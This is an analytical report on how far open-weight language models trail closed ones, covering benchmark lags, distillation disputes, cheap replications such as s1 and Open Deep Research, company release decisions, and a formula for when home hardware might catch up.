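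Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Because the groups tested the same model, their estimates of its lag behind closed models differ only because they used different tests and different ways of judging whether it matched a closed model.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
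|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding ability | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| SemiAnalysis, agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| UK government, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

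The company that sells GLM-5.2 gives the shortest estimate of the lag, but CAISI's results contradict it. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. GLM-5.2 did as well as any closed model on the mathematics benchmarks, where nearly all the models scored above 95 percent.

The two UK results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer exercises in which a model must attack a simulated computer network by itself. One exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

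DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern as GLM-5.2. On the short tasks it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking knowledge or because it fails to follow a long plan.

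The lag varied even more between kinds of test for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and above the best American models in web design tests. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's leading model until June, so the lag in the text ranking was under three months. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability.

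| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which was released a month earlier, but it was far behind the closed models. Users may hardly notice the lag when they ask a model to answer questions or design a web page, but they will notice it when they want the model to work alone for hours.

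Later measurements by Epoch AI also found lags of more than half a year on particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, with earlier closed models in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

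Some features of these tests make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. CAISI tested closed models with some of their safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse hacking tasks. The public versions have these safeguards on, so an ordinary customer's advantage over someone with an open model on such tasks is smaller than the results suggest.

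### Whether the lag is getting shorter

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that open models are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, because a benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it. For each era, they choose benchmarks from that time, scale the scores on each so that the best is 100, and average them. They then measure how long an open model took to match the era's first important closed model.

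| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbots | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The first figure is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

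Three data points are not much of a trend, and the last depends on which model is chosen to start the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the era's benchmarks. An open model took six months to match GPT-5.2, 30 percent less than in the previous era. The method also measures only the time to match the first closed model of an era. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released two better models.

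Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. This is partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

AISI also found that the gap narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Barry's result of 6–7 months in October suggests that the narrowing may not have lasted, though the tests were different.

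One benchmark can easily produce a trend that does not appear across a wider set. *Prediction* (2026), by the software company Doubleword, plots open models' lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' main index and extends the line, which reaches zero around December 3, 2026. When Doubleword repeated the calculation for 18 separate Artificial Analysis measures, the average lag was just under five months and was not shrinking.

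On December 3, 2026, the day the lag was supposed to disappear, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published a new estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models.

Other recent figures are less favorable to open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quotes Mozilla's September 2026 estimate of a three-to-six-month lag, and adds that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to the outputs of closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that November, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

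These scores can't be compared with those from June, when the older GLM-5.2 scored 51, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests. The lag clearly fell from well over a year in 2023 to less than nine months in early 2025. Since then, estimates have depended more on the test than on the date, so it is hard to tell whether the lag is still falling.

### Amazon's Ergo

The newest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, passed 85 percent at ten times the cost.

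Ergo failed 35 in 100 tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 5.5, which failed 15. Its odds of success were about a third of Opus 5.5's. On CAISI's scale, a threefold difference in odds is about 200 points, the same as the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different and Amazon had an interest in choosing a test that suits its model.

A difference of 20 percentage points can't be converted into months without knowing how earlier closed models scored on the same test. Using other scores, Raschka estimates that Ergo is 177 days behind, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. The Rundown AI reports that the Chinese model scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

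### Models that stay inside the companies

All these lags start from the day a company released its closed model, but the company had the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable.

For a home user, the lag should be measured from the closed model's release, because nobody outside the company could use the model before then. A measure of how far ahead the leading companies are in what they can build should also include the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If a company released a model 114 days after finishing it, and an open model matched it four months later, the open model would arrive nearly eight months after the closed one was finished. The gap in ability to build models would be somewhat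 smaller, because developers of open models also need time between training and release.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, so they don't explain why the measured lag has fallen. This is a good answer to the claim that the decline is an illusion, but the closed models' lead is still longer than release dates suggest. Some closed models are never released, so no public benchmark can include them.

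### Models that fit on one gaming card

Someone whose PC can't hold a model like GLM-5.2 gets little benefit from open models trailing by only three to eight months. For an August 2025 study, Epoch AI therefore counted only open models that fit on the best gaming card of the time when stored at 4 bits per parameter. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. For each measure, it fitted one straight line to the best scores of these small models over time and another to the best scores of all models, then calculated the average distance between the lines.

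| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The fourth, the lag on LM Arena, was shrinking quickly, as small models were gaining 125 rating points a year and the best models only 80. The highest-rated small model in the tables, a Qwen model from July 2025, was rated 1,382. The first closed model to pass that rating was OpenAI's o1, less than eight months earlier, so the average lag of 12.4 months was already out of date for the newest models.

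Part of the progress came from better gaming cards. Qwen2.5 32B matched Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond 6.6 months after Opus came out, but it exceeds Epoch AI's size limit for the RTX 4090, the best gaming card when the Qwen model was released. The first model in the tables to do as well within that limit was Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, 9.4 months after Opus.

Epoch AI's limits assume that a model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models often write 20,000, which Epoch AI estimates takes 15 GB of working memory instead of about 7. That would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, and lengthen the lag. Newer designs that need less working memory avoid much of this problem.

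Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the study, but its later data allow a rough check. Its index table from May 2026 includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.88 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months.

The Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, one point more than GPT-5.4 from March. If the index didn't change over the summer, a model that can run on a gaming card was at most about six months behind.

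That result did not hold on a later version of the index, where Qwen3.8 27B scores only 20. If this is the version on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, the small model is much further behind than it seemed in August. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that tuning to benchmarks may make the lag in real use somewhat longer than its figures indicate.

None of the four measures in the 2025 study mainly tests recall of obscure facts, the weak point of small models. Nobody has published *Jeopardy!* scores, with dates, for enough closed models to measure how many months open models trail them on quiz questions.

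## What open projects take from well-funded companies

The students who rebuilt Watson worked only from IBM's papers, because IBM never released the code. Open projects today can get four things from companies: the weights (parameters) of finished models, published methods, answers generated by the companies' models, and paid access to models on the companies' servers. Most open projects use several of these, and a company can stop supplying any of them.

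### Who makes the small open models

Epoch AI listed 44 entries for its August 2025 study of models that fit on a gaming graphics card, and a few were versions of the same model.

| Maker | Entries |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12 |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Microsoft | 4 |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, LG | 3 each |
| Tencent | 2 |
| OpenAI, IBM, Xiaomi | 1 each |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 1 |
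| University groups and Nous Research | 4 |

Companies with large research budgets made 39 of the 44, and a government-funded institute made one. The makers of the other four each fine-tuned a company's model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions made s1-32B and s1.1-32B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. The startup Nous Research made DeepHermes 3 from a Mistral model. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, made Vicuna-13B from Meta's Llama 2, using about 125,000 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had shared online.

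DeepSeek's three entries are also fine-tuned Qwen models, so 17 of the 44 began as Alibaba's. The table is a partial list and omits the OLMo models, which the non-profit Ai2 trained from scratch. But a wider count also shows how much open projects rely on a few companies. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that in September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Chinese models.

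Companies still make the leading open models in late 2026. The strongest Chinese ones include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Tencent's Hy4. Outside China, Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. For home users, Meta's Muse Glimmer may matter more. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters, so a 4-bit version would fit on an RTX 5090.

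Outsiders mostly adapt such models. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes BTL-3, an add-on that specialises Qwen3.6-27B for programming. BTL-3's makers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, using far less memory than ordinary training.

### A reasoning model for $20

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. OpenAI didn't publish the method, and many groups tried to reproduce it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to do so.

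1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the marking. This left 24,496 questions.
3. Claude sorted the questions by subject, and the researchers chose 1,000 from 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning.
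4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on the 1,000 examples.

They also made the finished model reason for longer by blocking its stop signal and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected the count to three after "Wait" was added.

| Model | AIME 2024, mathematics | MATH500, mathematics | GPQA Diamond, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
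| s1, without "Wait" | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with "Wait" | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

s1 beat o1-preview on mathematics but was nearly 14 points behind on science questions. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning helped it solve two more problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30.

SiliconANGLE reported the result under the headline *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025). Muennighoff gave a lower cost, about $20, in an interview quoted by Bailey (2025) in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*. That estimate fits the training time, since fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which comes to $21 at $3 an hour.

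That $20 covers only the last step, fine-tuning. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. At the price of Karpathy's GPT-2 run, renting that much computation would cost about $6.4 million, roughly 300,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The $20 also excludes the cost of running Gemini and Claude on the examples, and everything Google and Anthropic spent building those models.

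A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and Claude judged only 53.6 percent of Gemini's answers in the set correct, so the fine-tuning probably taught Qwen to reason at length with what it already knew. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Choosing the thousand at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by about 30 percent on average, while training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain.

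Google could have objected to the project. Its terms forbid customers to use Gemini's programming interface to develop competing models, according to The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour*. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 for the next version, s1.1. DeepSeek's license explicitly allows this use, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. In Epoch AI's table, s1.1 scored 63.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, four points more than s1.

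### Open Deep Research

In early February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a system that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. It combines a language model with an *agent framework*, a program that carries out the model's plans step by step and lets it use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI revealed little about the framework. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes how Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the results and publish a framework that anyone could use.

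It measured its progress on GAIA, a set of questions that usually require several searches. One asks which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a film prop. GPT-4 alone gets less than 7 percent of the questions right.

| System | GAIA validation questions right |
|---|---|
| Magentic-One, the best earlier open framework | about 46% |
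| Hugging Face's Open Deep Research | 55.15% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.36% |

Most of Hugging Face's improvement came from letting the model write its actions as short programs. When the team had the model write them in JSON, a standard format for structured data, the score fell to 33 percent. A good framework therefore made a large difference, and outsiders could write one in a day.

The researchers could replicate OpenAI's tool in 24 hours because they didn't have to build every part themselves. The text browser and file reader came from Microsoft's Magentic-One, and the model was OpenAI's o1. The project's leader, Aymeric Roucher, said the agent "worked well" with o1 (Tangermann, *Researchers Replicate OpenAI's Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours*). When the public demonstration failed, some users received error messages from OpenAI's service. One request had grown to 419,624 tokens, over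 the model's limit of 128,000.

*Agents Go Deep* notes that Hugging Face didn't try to reproduce OpenAI's training. That may explain part of the 12-point gap. Hugging Face thought OpenAI's better web browser also helped, but nobody has tested how much the training and the browser each contributed.

Open Deep Research came close to matching OpenAI's system, but the version that did so used o1, which was available only on OpenAI's servers, so nobody could run it entirely at home. Alibaba later released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, according to McConnon in *Deep research on a dime*. It removed the need for paid access to OpenAI's model, but the replacement also came from a large company.

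### Whether distillation copies ability or style

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders train on the finished text, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.

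Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley doubted that open models could match proprietary ones by imitating their answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests with known answers, however, fine-tuning barely improved the models' scores, except on tasks common in the training examples. The fine-tuning reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

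Researchers at Microsoft replied within weeks with *Orca* (2023). They argued that earlier models trained on larger models' answers had been given too few examples, most of which lacked explanations. They trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that included step-by-step explanations. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about as high as ChatGPT.

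The results from 2025 support Microsoft's side on reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a student model can't score points for style, yet fine-tuning nearly doubled Qwen's score. But Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model matters. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on AIME and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent.

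Their finding about facts also still seems to hold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI apparently distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. Distillation is therefore less useful for building a home system that answers quiz questions than its results in mathematics suggest.

### How much of the short lag distillation explains

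The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 8 months, although the developers of open-weight models have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such companies might make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs.

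Better methods don't obviously favor the smaller companies, since richer ones can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying helps smaller companies, but richer ones can copy too, and a company that copies a method still needs months for experiments and a new training run. Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. It guesses that distillation cuts a company's compute needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

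The evidence for a several-fold saving is thin. Distilling R1 into Qwen cut training compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on mathematics, so the saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 matched comparable open models with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, but the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

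If distillation cuts the compute needed threefold, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still be short by a factor of 3.3. Because 3 × 3.3 is about 10, distillation would close about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If the leaders' compute grows at a steady rate, it would also roughly halve the time by which the company trails them. A sixfold saving, the most that Olmo 3's results could support, would reduce both the gap and the time by a little over three-quarters.

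American companies say distillation is a large part of the explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic couldn't say precisely how much the companies gained, but called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was saying unauthorised distillation was rapidly closing the gap, and was asking for tighter export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument.

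Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, which allegedly had at least 10 million of the exchanges, could have collected 100 billion tokens. That is far more than the about 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1 into the Qwen models.

But MiniMax, the company with the most exchanges, did not make the best open model. The best in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which Anthropic's February accusation didn't name. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because Z.ai might have used other sources or escaped notice. Still, if distillation from Claude were the main reason for the short lag, MiniMax would probably be further ahead.

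In Interconnects, Lambert argues that the focus on distillation misses how companies keep up. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new training tasks and datasets, and their followers later buy similar ones at a steep discount. Cloutier and colleagues similarly describe rivals working out what a leading company has done and repeating it, which distillation speeds up.

American companies also distill Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American startup Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in the training of its open-weight model, Inkling. Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that generally all AI companies distill other companies' models.

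### Attempts to prevent distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspicious accounts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In October 2026, Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

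These measures have limits. A company can block a fraudulent account, but Tom's Hardware reports that developers also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations. After users complained about privacy, Anthropic withdrew hidden code that tracked the location of people using its programming tool. The surest defense is to keep the best models away from the public, but that means giving up sales.

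The restrictions will probably affect small projects more than the companies they are meant to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 59,029 answers, less than 1 percent of what MiniMax allegedly collected, but a university group can't easily break a supplier's terms or set up thousands of accounts.

### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

Companies that release weights usually expect to earn money from something else. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, and The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* points out that these models encourage developers to keep using its chips. Nvidia also learns from training them what its next chips will need to do, as one of its vice-presidents explains in an interview quoted by Turing Post. Baidu, which also makes chips, can use open models to attract developers to its own hardware and software, according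 to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

Other companies hope to weaken a rival's business or to have outsiders improve their models for free. *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (Yoon) gave these as reasons for the Chinese releases of early 2025. Yoon also warned that the companies might later restrict access to earn revenue, and that the Chinese government might want more control.

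Both predictions have partly come true. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept its strongest new Qwen models closed in spring 2026. It later released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, but in November it again introduced a flagship model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They add that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from Hy4 before releasing it, so a downloaded model may be weaker than the one its maker has.

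In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Qwen3.8-Max exceeds the parameter threshold. A model that fits on a gaming card is far below both numerical limits. By the rule of six, Qwen 3 32B took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fourteenth of the compute threshold, and its parameter count is a sixtieth of the limit. The rules would therefore mainly affect people with servers, unless officials interpret the leaderboard test broadly. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already received approval to release models abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media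 says* (2026).

Meta has changed course even more visibly. It began releasing the Llama models in 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favor of open models. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Four months later it released Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

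A change of chief executive can also put releases in doubt. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that when Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days in late 2026, supporters of open models wondered whether the company would remain as committed to them. Nvidia says it will.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. The comparison is misleading about what happens when a company stops contributing. Volunteers can continue writing an open-source program on their own computers, but they can only adapt the last model released because they can't afford to train a successor of the same quality.

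Licenses are a smaller problem for home users. Willison (2025) found in July that Qwen's and Z.ai's models had standard open-source licenses, while Kimi K2's license added conditions. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that users of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super lose their rights under its license if they remove the model's safety features without replacing them or sue Nvidia over patents or copyright. Someone using the model to answer quiz questions at home is unlikely to break such terms, but a startup building a product on it has to read them carefully.

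### What would remain after a withdrawal

**Paid access** to a company's models can end suddenly. In 2026 the US government abruptly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, then soon reversed the decision (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*). A project like Open Deep Research can switch to an open-weight model without rewriting much of its framework. It would lose accuracy, probably more on long tasks, where open models are further behind.

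**Model outputs** are easier to replace. The s1 team switched to a different teacher model and got a better student, and the examples it had already collected are still free to download. If developers could no longer distill any closed model, they could still use open-weight models as teachers. Students could not learn from them the abilities that only closed models have, and developers would need more reinforcement learning, which takes more compute.

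**Published methods** save time, but outsiders can sometimes do without them. DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, months before it published the details. Academic researchers built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, from a general description and released it seven months after the announcement. According to Epoch AI, they trained it for four weeks on 64 graphics cards, and it scored about 80 percent on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies also made reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. But these were skilled teams with good hardware. Hobbyists would probably have to wait for such a team to work out an unpublished method and share it.

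**Released weights** are the hardest to replace, but a company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that withdrawing a model later would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. If Google withdrew Gemma 2 27B, someone with a copy on a home computer would still have a better *Jeopardy!* player than Watson, and could still add new documents to the search index and fine-tune the model for new tasks.

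If companies stopped releasing new weights, only groups such as Ai2 would still release new models, and they have a small fraction of the leading companies' compute. Even Ai2 relied partly on other developers' models, which it distilled to train Olmo 3.

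## Forecasting when a home computer catches up

A group with a small fraction of a leading company's compute can reach the company's present level by waiting. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so the same budget can train a better model each year. We can estimate the length of the wait with a short formula.

### The waiting time

Suppose a company trained a model with R times the compute that a community can afford. Each year the community's budget buys h times as much computation as the year before, and better methods divide the computation needed for the same result by a. After t years the budget goes (h × a)^t times as far. The community can train an equally good model once this equals R, so

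wait in years = ln R ÷ ln(h × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, renting the compute for Grok 4, the largest known training run, would cost about $900 million at the price of Karpathy's GPT-2 run. For a group with $9,000, R is therefore 100,000. If hardware becomes 40 percent better value each year (h = 1.4) and methods improve threefold (a = 3), the wait is

ln 100,000 ÷ ln 4.2 = 11.51 ÷ 1.435 = 8.0 years

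With better hardware alone, it would be 34 years.

The forecast depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a group with ten times as much money would save only 1.6 years. The yearly rates matter far more, and estimates of them differ widely.

### The price of computing

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023 (h = 1.49), with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

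A community probably gains less than this, because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, while outsiders who rent them also pay the companies' profit margin.

Home hardware has recently become worse value. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, the cheapest new RTX 5090 in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025 and $5,000 a year later. Because the card was the same, h for that year was 0.45. In October, TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reported a rumor that Nvidia was about to stop making the card.

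If prices kept rising at that rate, the eight-year wait in the example would become 38 years, and the group would never catch up if *a* were below 2.2. Prices are unlikely to double every year for long, but even a few years without improvement would lengthen the wait.

### The pace of better methods

Many people put *a* at 3 or 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three such estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). These estimates are less consistent than they look, because Epoch AI measured the compute needed for training, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running a finished model.

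Other estimates for training range from 1.6 to 60:

- Gundlach gets 1.6 by comparing models of the same size trained on the same data, so the figure excludes gains from better text.
- An earlier paper that he co-wrote, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), implies about 2.2 for models trained with 10²³ FLOP.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and gets 6, or about 9 if it counts only the models with the most efficient methods.
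- Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute. Its 60 is a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement.

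The table shows the wait for R = 100,000, first with Epoch AI's rate for data-center chips and then with no improvement in hardware prices.

| Source of a | a per year | Wait if h = 1.49 | Wait if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 13 years | 24 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 10 years | 14 years |
| The common figure | 3 | 8 years | 10 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 5 years | 6 years |
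| Ho | 10 | 4 years | 5 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |

The high estimates depend on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to guess. In an extreme case that Ho gives, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Ho also has doubts about his own estimate of a tenfold gain per year, which implies that methods became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, although the two models' designs are fairly similar.

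Part of the explanation may be that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend held up to 10²³ FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could then come from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Companies gained so much from these changes partly because they were training ever larger models.

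If that is right, the value of *a* is lower for a community that can afford only small training runs than for the companies. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation across five powers of ten.

### Checking the formula against past cases

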